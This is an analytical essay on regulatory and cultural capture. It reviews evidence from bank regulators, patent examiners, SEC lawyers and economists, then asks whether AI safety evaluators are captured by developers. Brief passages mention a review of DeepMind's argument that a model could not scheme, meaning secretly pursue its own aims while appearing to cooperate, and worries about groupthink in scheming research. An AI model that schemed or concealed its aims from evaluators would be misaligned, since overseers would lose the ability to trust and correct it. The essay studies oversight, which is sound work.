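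The secrecy makes the interviews more credible than most testimony about capture, since nobody was speaking for an audience. But they record opinions given after a disaster that needed explaining, and Beim had no comparison with a regulator that had done better. He also found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers weakened findings to reach consensus. Examiners who keep quiet to please a manager may help a bank as much as those who defer to it, but they aren't deferring to the industry.

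Carmen Segarra's recordings are ambiguous in the same way. The New York Fed hired Segarra, a lawyer, as part of its response to the crisis and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly taped about 46 hours of meetings there and with her New York Fed colleagues. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* dates the recordings to between November 2011 and May 2012. The New York Fed fired her after seven months.

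Many of the tapes concern a deal in January 2012. Goldman charged a fee of about $40 million to take temporary ownership of some shares from the Spanish bank Santander, which made Santander's capital position look stronger. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, thought the deal was "legal but shady" and told colleagues that he wanted to keep Goldman's executives nervous. But after the team questioned them, one examiner worried that Goldman might stop volunteering such information if the team seemed too critical. The team discussed a letter that would express concern without requiring Goldman to do anything, and it isn't clear whether anyone sent it. The examiner was worried even though banks are legally obliged to answer the New York Fed's questions. An evaluator who has no such power and sees only what a company agrees to show would have much more reason to worry.

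Segarra lost her job after a dispute about whether Goldman had a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman had no policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. A Goldman executive had told her that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest, and Segarra and another examiner say that colleagues who examined other banks agreed with her. Silva then found a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. He pressed her to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and needed to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, though she offered to let her superiors overrule her after she submitted her findings. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code wouldn't have met the guidance. The New York Fed says it dismissed her purely for her performance, and a judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on the merits.

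These recordings are good evidence of deference but weaker evidence of cultural capture. Silva does not sound much like a man who identified with Goldman. He told his team that when Goldman's executives balked at helping to save Lehman Brothers in 2008, he was disappointed that "they weren't thinking as Americans". He backed off the Santander deal because the general counsel told him the New York Fed lacked the power to stop it. Segarra's manager advised her to sound less certain and to seek consensus before using the word "definitely". Most of the pressure heard on the recordings came from inside the regulator, and it may have had little to do with how anyone felt about bankers.

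The tapes also don't separate the influence of culture from that of pay. Nobody on them discusses a job at Goldman, but people rarely would. Segarra had applied to work there at least three times, and she was the toughest examiner on the team, so wanting a job at a bank evidently doesn't make everyone lenient toward it. The method would work well in other professions if researchers had dated drafts or minutes instead of secret recordings. They could follow a finding from its first version to its last and see who asked for each change and why.

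### Does a future job make people lenient?

Studies of the revolving door have far better data on decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, examined about a million applications to the US patent office between 2001 and 2015. Many patent examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patents for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000. Examiners know which firm filed each application because its name is on the cover sheet of the office's letters.

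Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same patent examiner treated different firms. Examiners granted patents 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often to firms that later hired them, against an overall grant rate of 63%. Citations from later patents are a common measure of a patent's quality, and the patents they granted to these firms received 21–27% fewer, so better inventions don't explain the higher grant rate. The patent office also assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners couldn't easily pick out strong applications from firms they liked.

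Perhaps an examiner who happened to admire a firm both approved its patents and later wanted to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways, and the results mostly point to jobs:

- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, by about 4 to 7 percentage points, although those firms never hired them.
- The favouritism towards future employers averaged about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7 in weak ones.
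- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

The second result is particularly hard to explain by culture alone, because friendship and admiration shouldn't halve in a recession. But Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge that social norms could produce the same pattern as a tacit exchange of patents for jobs. An examiner may go easy on a firm because it feels rude to annoy people she is about to ask for a favour. That reluctance is partly financial and partly social, and the grant rate can't separate the two motives.

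Researchers could also compare decisions made by the same person in other professions, especially where chance determines who assesses what. This accounts for assessors who are lenient with everyone. To study culture, researchers would compare how an assessor treats firms where they have close friends, rather than future employers, with how they treat other firms. They would then check whether the leniency also appears among people who never want to leave their jobs.

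The prospect of an industry job can also make officials tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later left for private law firms. On the whole, those who left did about as well as their colleagues or better, judged by the damages they won, how often criminal proceedings accompanied their cases, and how often they charged chief executives. We would expect them to have done worse if lawyers go easy on defendants to please future employers.

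The toughest enforcement came from SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency, the firms with most to gain from a friendly regulator. When the firm was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than in the middle of the range, the lawyer's SEC cases had 28% higher damages and were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. deHaan and colleagues think such firms pay for expertise, which a lawyer demonstrates by winning. The ablest lawyers may also win more and then get the best offers. The study adjusts for education and experience, but those are rough measures of ability.

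Some results point the other way. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington had a weaker record on criminal proceedings, and defence firms that employed many former SEC lawyers tended to get lower damages for their clients. deHaan and colleagues suggest that SEC lawyers might go easier on former colleagues who are now personal friends, which would be capture through relationships. Former insiders may also just know how to negotiate with the SEC.

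The patent and SEC findings conflict less than they appear to. No lawyer in the SEC sample joined a law firm they had litigated against, so the study measures general toughness and can't detect favours to a particular future employer. The patent study can detect such favours, and it also found that the patents granted by examiners who later left were of slightly higher quality overall, with 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Ambitious officials may do better work in general and still make exceptions for the firms they hope to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite similar research on credit rating analysts, who have no legal power over the companies they rate. Analysts gave modestly higher ratings to companies that later employed them, and in one of the studies those analysts were also more accurate overall.

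The most useful part of the SEC study for cultural capture is a shorter analysis of where the lawyers had worked before. A lawyer who has left a defence firm is no longer paid by it, but might still think like a defence lawyer. deHaan and colleagues had career histories for 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, and in 141 of them the lawyer had come from private practice. These lawyers were no more lenient than the others on any of the three measures, even when their old firms often defended clients against the SEC. This counts against the idea that an industry background leaves a lasting bias, and unlike the Dutch survey, it is based on real decisions. But the sample is small enough that the analysis could miss a modest effect, and working for a defence firm is not quite the same as working in the industry it defends.

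The bigger gap is that the study covers only cases the SEC filed. A sympathetic lawyer could do far more for a company by dropping the investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in heavily publicised cases, where the SEC could hardly avoid bringing charges, and found none. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. An essay in ProMarket describes another influence these measures would miss. SEC lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers, who tend to be hostile to private lawsuits by shareholders, and almost never with the lawyers who bring those suits. SEC lawyers might pick up this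 hostility and use their discretion to make private suits harder, while remaining tough in their own cases. Cox and Thomas reviewed the research on SEC enforcement staff in *Revolving Elites* (2019) and called it inconclusive.

The comparison by past employer is worth repeating in other professions because it is one of the few in which the financial motive is weaker but the cultural one remains. It would work best in a profession with records of the cases people chose not to pursue.

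### Can experts be captured without holding office?

Economists who study business have no power over companies, but many depend on them. In *Preventing Economists’ Capture*, Zingales (2013), a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that the forces economists blame for the capture of regulators can be expected to have captured economists too. In a shorter version for the university's business school, he pointed out that private data give researchers an advantage in a competitive field, and that economists get such data by earning a reputation for treating their sources nicely. Business people also make up a large part of economists' natural audience outside universities.

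According to a news report quoted in mathbabe's blog post *Quantitative analysis of regulatory capture* (2012), economists with a favourable attitude to business are more likely to get consulting, expert-witness and research contracts. Zingales had himself accepted speaking fees from an investment firm and a private bank, according to the same report.

In a small test, Zingales examined the 150 most-downloaded papers on executive pay, a subject he thought people could legitimately argue either way. He found that economics journals were more likely to publish papers whose conclusions favoured management, and that other researchers were more likely to cite them. Business-school professors wrote more of these pro-management papers than other economists did.

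The results fit other explanations about as well as they fit capture. The papers that favoured management may have been better, since the evidence can favour one answer even when both are respectable. Economists who already thought well of managers may also have been more likely to take jobs in business schools. That would be convergence, because the schools would have attracted the opinion, not produced it. Even if the schools did change their professors' minds, Zingales's comparison can't separate culture from pay, because business-school professors spend their days among managers and future managers and are also well placed to sell them advice.

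Unlike the other studies, the finding about journals raises the possibility that a field's published consensus could shift towards an industry even if the industry never influenced most of the individual authors. Suppose every economist reached an honest, independent view on executive pay, but editors preferred papers favourable to management. Readers of the leading journals would see a profession that leaned towards management, and young economists would learn which conclusions get published.

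Zingales's method is easy to copy. Researchers would choose a disputed question on which an industry has a clear interest, have people classify each paper's conclusion without knowing who wrote it, and compare authors who rely on the industry for data or income with authors who don't. To separate cultural influence from that reliance, they would also need authors who have close ties to the industry but receive no data or income from it. Knowing what each author believed before the ties began would help even more.

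## Can people who are not regulators be captured?

People who are not regulators can't be captured in the strict sense, because regulatory capture is something an industry does to regulation, and most safety researchers neither write nor enforce rules. But governments act on advice, so an industry can influence the rules by influencing the advisers. This is indirect capture, in which the influence passes through intermediaries such as academics, think tanks and private evaluators.

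*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of capture that could apply to safety researchers. In academic capture, a company influences scholars, perhaps by funding their laboratory, and the scholars influence policymakers. In private regulator capture, the intermediary is an organisation such as an auditor or a standards body. One example in the paper is a company whose close relationship with its auditors leads to ineffective audits. The paper counts either form as capture only if the intermediaries go on to influence policy and the resulting policy is against the public interest.

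The claim that developers have culturally captured AI safety researchers therefore needs four premises:

1. Governments and the public rely on safety researchers' judgement.
2. That judgement differs from what it would be without the researchers' ties to developers.
3. The difference favours developers over the public.
4. The difference arises through identity, status or relationships, and not through evidence or pay.

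Cultural capture requires all four conditions. If nobody relies on the researchers, their bias does the public little harm. If they would have reached the same view without ties to developers, the explanation is convergence. If the ties make them stricter towards developers, the public gains. If money changed their minds, the capture is material rather than cultural.

### What AI policy experts reported

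Wei and colleagues made the main attempt so far to apply capture to AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts including congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers drew up a list of codes, the other two independently applied it to the transcripts, and the first two settled any disagreements. Wei and colleagues describe agreement between the coders as very high but give no figure.

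Agenda-setting, or steering policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others, came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, academic capture in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Status, one of Kwak's three mechanisms, came up in 7. One expert thought elected officials adopted executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

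These numbers count the interviews that treated a mechanism as important, in a small, non-random sample, so they don't show that agenda-setting is twice as powerful as status. The findings on status also concern politicians who admire executives, and the message that status helped to spread was often that people who really understand AI aren't afraid of it, while safety researchers mostly argue the opposite. The closest the study comes to safety researchers is a policy analyst's remark that AI auditors were probably under "a bit of indirect influence" because they attend and speak at the same events as people from the industry.

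Two results count against the thesis. First, no interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought bank regulators identified with banks. Where group identity mattered, it was mostly because lobbyists appealed to party loyalty or, in Europe, to national interest. Second, most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

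The first result deserves some weight. The interviewees had no employer in the industry to protect, and they saw an early version of a table that lists group identity by name, which probably gave them a cue to mention it. But they were talking about officials, and no authority in the US, the UK or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so few people had a job in which they could have come to identify with the companies they regulated. The interviews provide very little evidence about whether an evaluator who tests a developer's models identifies with that developer.

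### What can a count of news stories show?

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, took their evidence from journalism. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery and the sponsorship of research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes.

The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five of the 100 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

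Two people separately chose which mechanisms applied to each of the 100 articles. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed their answers and agreed on final labels, which is a reasonable way to settle disagreements. Still, so much initial disagreement suggests that the definitions of the mechanisms leave a lot to the reader's judgment.

The most frequent mechanisms include disregarding existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, and interpreting them in self-serving ways. These aren't capture in the usual sense either, because a company can break a law without influencing the people who wrote it or enforce it.

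None of the 27 mechanisms concerns identity, status or friendship. The nearest is governments adopting the industry's framing, which could result from cultural capture but could also have many other causes. News reports are a poor place to look for cultural capture, because journalists report donations, meetings and appointments but rarely learn that an evaluator admires the person whose work she is checking. Its absence from the results is therefore no evidence that it's rare. A count of news reports can show which tactics journalists have reported and which arguments accompanied them (the most common was that regulation stifles innovation), but not how often the tactics worked.

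### Do governments and the public rely on safety researchers?

The first premise has become much stronger since Wei and colleagues did their interviews, because lawmakers have begun to give outside evaluators a formal role. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list the American laws and bills:

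- Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits concerning catastrophic risk, starting in 2028.
- California created a system in September 2026 for officially recognising independent verification organisations, though developers don't have to use one.
- Connecticut set up a pilot programme in May 2026 under which the state can choose up to five such organisations.
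- The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an outside assessment every six months.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and guidance from the US standards agency NIST also call for independent outside assessors in some circumstances, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Anthropic notes that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

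Governments will struggle to find people for this work who have no ties to developers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observes that most expertise in the safety of the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask people who know more, and that the dominant technology companies that supply the answers have an interest in what those answers are. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the situation to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts on AI policy were unconnected to the industry.

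The public seems willing to rely on experts too. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 56% of Americans said they would trust independent subject-matter experts to develop guardrails for AI. The survey came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, so its wording may have favoured the idea.

People can rely on evaluators without deferring to them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, writes in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that they know of no company that has ever had to block, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. If that is right, evaluators have so far affected developers' reputations more than their releases. The first premise is still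 the best supported of the four, and mandatory audits will strengthen it.

### Would they judge differently without the ties?

The second premise could mean that individual researchers changed their minds because of their ties to developers, or that those ties changed which researchers governments hear from. Assessing the evidence on this premise first requires comparing capture with convergence.

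Suppose 50 of 100 researchers think a model is dangerous and 50 think it's safe. The developer invites 20 of them to inspect the model and publish their conclusions, and all 20 come from the second group. They are all sincere and would have held the same view without the invitation. But an official who reads the 20 reports will think experts agree the model is safe.

An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that this happens in academia, where companies can back scholars whose sincere convictions already "happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying scholars to change their views. So a researcher accused of capture who replies "I have always thought this" may be telling the truth without answering the accusation. But if the developer chose its reviewers for their opinions and rewarded them with funding or access, the process isn't really cultural.

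Critics often support the second premise by pointing to shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues quote Miranda Bogen and two co-authors at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, along with similar schools of thought about AI risk. Shared beliefs may well weaken scrutiny, because people who make the same assumptions tend to miss the same problems. But we can't tell from this whether the entanglement produced the shared beliefs or the shared beliefs brought these people together.

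### Does the difference favour developers?

Critics of safety researchers disagree about what the researchers get wrong. The ControlAI adviser thinks evaluators are far too relaxed about extinction. The adviser argues that by testing one model at a time, evaluators accept that developers may carry on until somebody proves a particular system dangerous. The adviser thinks developers should instead have to prove that their research won't kill everyone. Kalkar and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint. They think evaluation focuses too much on catastrophe and neglects the ordinary harms of AI in workplaces and public services, and that this suits developers. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause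 $1 billion in damage.

Both complaints could be sound, but they assume different accounts of the public interest, which is why Carpenter and Moss want accusers to define it first. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so it isn't surprising that critics disagree. Someone who thinks a pause in AI development is best for the public will find nearly every evaluator biased towards developers, while a critic who considers extinction a distraction may find the same evaluators biased because they take it too seriously.

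A reply posted under the ControlAI adviser's essay offers another explanation of the evaluators' approach. In common-law countries, people who want an industry regulated already have to persuade legislators. American drug makers had to prove that their products were safe and effective only after 1962, when public outrage over a disaster led to new powers for a system that earlier laws had set up. Evaluators with no sympathy for developers could accept today's burden of proof because they hope to build a similar system.

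Some of their findings are unwelcome to developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The review found gaps in the argument that were important given the stakes of deploying the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

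These cases show that outside reviewers can be useful, but they don't quite refute the third premise, because a developer also gains when someone finds a fault it can repair. A finding that would delay a profitable model for months would be a harder test. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument were also gentle in presenting the gaps as a reflection of the state of the field and not as a failing unique to the company. They explained that they had taken care to be constructive because published criticism might discourage developers from sharing such documents. That may have been sensible, and the gaps may have been typical, but a reviewer who didn't need developers' goodwill would have had less reason to worry about discouraging them.

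### Is it culture, evidence or pay?

The reviewers' worry was about access, not about identity, status or friendship, which makes it a poor example for the fourth premise.

Researchers have not been captured if good evidence persuaded them. The case is less clear when a developer chooses the evidence. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is safe because the company withheld the worst test results. The company has misled her without relying on a friendship with her. Wei and colleagues list this as information management, separately from cultural capture. Cultural influence would also play a part if she asked fewer questions because she trusted the person who sent the files.

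Separating cultural capture from material capture is harder. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) avoids the problem by defining "evaluator capture" as a danger that comes from an evaluator's dependence on revenue from the companies it evaluates, and it gives credit-rating agencies before 2008 as a precedent. This is material capture of an intermediary, and it could happen without any personal ties between the evaluator's staff and the companies' staff.

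*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator, Raggedy Andy, who has almost every kind of tie to the company he evaluates. He and his sister start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives her his shares and leaves to set up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity. He also worries that he won't be invited to do more evaluations if his report is critical.

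The story is an attack on AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman had already criticised the forum's twelve member organisations for their links to the industry in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 "has a soft spot for family, friends, and colleagues" and that it can't prevent the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. The story illustrates these loopholes well, but it doesn't isolate cultural capture, because the salary, equity and future invitations would tempt even an evaluator with no relative at the company. Without those incentives, Andy would still be judging a company that his sister runs, and only leniency in that situation would be cultural capture.

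Existing rules deal mostly with financial ties because they are easier to define. The Illinois law requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) refers to the SEC's rules for company auditors, which specify the financial, employment and business relationships that compromise independence. For evaluators working inside developers, it recommends full editorial control, no significant commercial ties and no payments that depend on the result. It also discusses rotating evaluators, which would limit how well they get to know a developer's staff but would require each newcomer to learn the company's systems. Gyges would go further on personal ties and points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

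Researchers who have social ties to developers but don't need their cooperation would make a useful comparison with evaluators who depend on access. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, may be one example. A comment on its behalf under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* says that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but "by no means an existential threat". If Redwood's staff were just as lenient as those evaluators, dependence on access would be a less convincing explanation of the leniency.

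### Are company safety staff captured or just employed?

Calling people captured implies that they owed their judgement to the public and that an industry drew them away from that duty. People don't say that a carmaker has captured its own crash-test engineers, because they are employees and employers expect loyalty. An AI developer's safety staff may feel a duty to the public, but they openly work for the developer.

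This objection is largely right. In practice, it would also be very hard to show that culture made the difference, because salary, shares and hopes of promotion all push an employee in the same direction as friendship and admiration. When Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff, readers knew the answers came from employees and could at least discount them.

The word "capture" fits better if a developer presents its safety staff as a check on the company and asks outsiders to trust them for that reason. Some people take these jobs to restrain their employer. If they gradually come to see every release as reasonable because their colleagues do, something very like cultural capture has happened, although the employer's own safeguard is the first to fail. This also harms the public, because outside evaluators and governments start from what the staff tell them.

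The objection no longer applies when someone leaves a developer for a government institute, because the new job comes with a public duty. They may bring the developer's outlook with them, though it is uncertain whether it lasts. deHaan and colleagues found no sign that SEC lawyers who came from private practice were more lenient, but the sample was small.

### Conflict of interest, socialisation and co-optation

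Cultural capture best describes an outside evaluator or government tester who is supposed to be independent and takes no money from a developer but has close friends who work there. Another description fits many other people in AI safety better.

A conflict of interest exists when someone has an interest that could distort a judgement others rely on. The term doesn't imply that any distortion has happened, so critics can use it without proving the second or third premise. They only have to show that the interest exists, such as shares or a job offer. It's the best description of company safety staff and of evaluators who hope to work for a developer. Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers is about such conflicts. The usual remedies are disclosure and recusal. Kalkar and colleagues accept that these can manage financial conflicts,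 but consider political and ideological ones harder to identify and contain. Recusal also has limits in a small field, because if everyone who understands a model knows the people who built it, there may be nobody left to review it.

Professional socialisation is the process by which newcomers learn what their colleagues regard as good evidence, a reasonable worry or an embarrassing overreaction. It happens in all professions and does not require industry influence. The term suits junior safety researchers whose teachers and co-authors move between nonprofits and developers, and who pick up the field's assumptions from both.

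Socialisation can turn into cultural capture if developers' employees set most of the profession's standards. Veltrop and de Haan concluded that a strong professional identity protects bank supervisors from capture, but supervisors and bankers belong to different professions, whereas AI safety evaluators often share a profession with the people they evaluate. Still, a shared background doesn't determine people's opinions. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a small circle of people at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

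The term "co-optation" comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick, who defined it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) as absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or decision-making to avert a threat to the organisation. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and developed a poor region of the American South. To win local support, the agency let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the main farmers' organisation run much of its farm programme. Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders get a visible role but little power, from informal co-optation, in which the organisation quietly gives real influence to people strong enough to threaten it.

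Embedded evaluators may be a case of formal co-optation. Those at Anthropic have a visible role and METR will publish its risk assessments, but Gyges points out that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Anthropic says it set up the arrangement because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, since some of the information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. These accounts could both be true, because a company can want accountability and also want to avoid stricter laws.

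Evaluators could be co-opted without changing their minds. They could even publish harsh reports and still help a developer by making outside regulation seem less necessary. The ControlAI adviser makes roughly this charge when describing evaluators as helping with companies' public relations. But in Selznick's account the influence ran both ways, and the Tennessee Valley Authority ended up defending the interests of the farm groups it had brought in. Embedded evaluators might change a developer in the same way, though the farm groups had political power and METR has very little.

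## What identity, status and social ties link safety researchers to developers?

Safety researchers and employees of AI developers often belong to the same community, and some are close friends, former colleagues or partners. Researchers have studied their shared identity in some depth. The evidence on status and personal relationships is mostly individual cases and people's own accounts. There also seem to be no good figures on how often people move between developers, evaluators, funders and government institutes. These ties give developers an opportunity to influence safety researchers, but they don't show that anyone's judgement changed.

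### A community with members on both sides

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, studies how people worried about AI risk build and maintain a community. It examines their web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's main ideas come from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority today), and the study of threats to human survival. According to the paper, community building and research reinforce each other.

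They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads books like *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of humanity. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the community's forums in the evenings. A friend from the same student group could as easily have joined an outside evaluator. The two would share books, vocabulary and acquaintances before either had to judge a model.

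The regulators Kwak describes came to see themselves as members of the financial world, whereas Ahmed and colleagues describe people who identify with a movement that has members in companies, universities and policy organisations. An evaluator could therefore trust a safety researcher at Anthropic as a fellow member of the movement without feeling any loyalty to Anthropic. That trust might still lead the evaluator to check less carefully. In the best experiment Kwak cites, Swiss officers expected more cooperation from their own platoon, and an evaluator might similarly expect candour from a fellow member of the movement.

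Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give another reason to think the field's identity involves more than its subject matter. On the simplest definition, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They argue that this definition is in tension with how the field's researchers and organisations think and talk about their work.

A description of a community's activities can't show how strongly any particular evaluator identifies with it, or whether developers contributed to that. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present-day harms, so their study can't show that safety researchers are unusually close-knit. Most fields have their own forums, prizes and career advice. The Dutch survey of bank supervisors measured identification directly, but nobody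 seems to have asked AI evaluators its questions.

The study's abstract and introduction drew only a few comments on LessWrong, a forum popular with the people it describes. Those comments were about readability, and one commenter couldn't find the main takeaway. Critics of the industry have given the study more weight. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes the culture that Ahmed and colleagues studied as driving much of today's research and policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues claim more modestly in their abstract that the community's members have a continuing say in global debates because they work in so many institutions.

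*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociology paper, interprets the same mixing of institutions more favourably. It analyses safety experiments, job advertisements and co-authorship, and its co-authorship map shows researchers with both academic and company credentials linking universities and companies. The paper treats the field's contradictions as productive features of a "trading zone" between universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, not as signs of immaturity or deception. People can trade without adopting one another's outlook, so a researcher who works with a developer hasn't necessarily come to identify with it.

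Even where a shared identity distorts judgement, it may not make people lenient. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a group of scientists who worry about groupthink in research on AI scheming. They think a small, tight-knit set of authors may be too quick to interpret ambiguous results as evidence of "rogue" AI, much as researchers once over-interpreted the behaviour of apes that seemed to use language. If they are right, the community's shared beliefs make its members exaggerate danger, whereas critics usually accuse captured evaluators of playing it down.

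### Does working with a developer confer standing?

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Without access to those models, he said, "It feels like the work you're doing is less relevant". According to the article, some company employees report having little more access than academics do, so part of the appeal may be prestige. But access to an unreleased model also lets researchers run experiments that nobody outside the company can run, and colleagues have good reason to be interested in the results. This makes it hard to separate prestige from practical value, a difficulty Kwak also had with famous economists.

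A better test of status is whether researchers adopt a developer's preferences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks they have done so in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. He called the surge of interest in the subject "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers.

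His explanation combines prestige with funding, but there are other explanations. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza." Many researchers presumably also thought the approach would work. To show that Anthropic's standing made the difference, someone would have to find researchers who took up the subject after Anthropic endorsed it, even though the results and the available money had not changed.

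The most direct admission comes from an Anthropic employee, who listed their own biases in a LessWrong comment: their social environment, "possession of a stable high-status job", reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the "inner ring dynamics" of being in the know. The testimony is useful because it was awkward to give, but it mostly concerns an employee's wish to keep their own status. Kwak's mechanism is deference to other people's status, which would matter most among outside evaluators, who don't have jobs at the developer.

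Working for a developer may impress other safety researchers, but it can also make people outside the field suspicious. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board, observed that people often dismiss industry warnings about rapid AI progress as hype. He expected to be more persuasive from outside the industry.

It is even less clear whether co-authorship with company staff confers standing. A map of joint papers can identify the people who connect institutions, but those people aren't necessarily admired. Interviews can also obscure status. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers what they expected from AI, which research would help most, and what mistakes their community had made. They were asked to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to other people's opinions. That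 is a sensible way to find out what people think, but it discourages the deference that someone studying status would want to observe.

A simple experiment would provide better evidence about status. Researchers could send the same paper to two groups of safety experts, with a developer's name on one version and a little-known university's on the other, and compare the ratings. Until someone runs a test like this, the evidence that status influences AI safety researchers is anecdotal.

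### Friends, partners and former colleagues

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand by 2025. People who joined the field early could know a large share of their colleagues personally, and some of them now hold senior positions, both at AI developers and outside them.

Some safety researchers and developers are linked as former colleagues. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Dario Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, which he now heads. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, one of Anthropic's main outside evaluators, began as a project.

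When Transformer published its article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving. Their household was therefore connected to a developer, an evaluator, a funder and a government institute. But Christiano is one of the best-known people in the field, so his career isn't evidence of how connected an ordinary researcher is.

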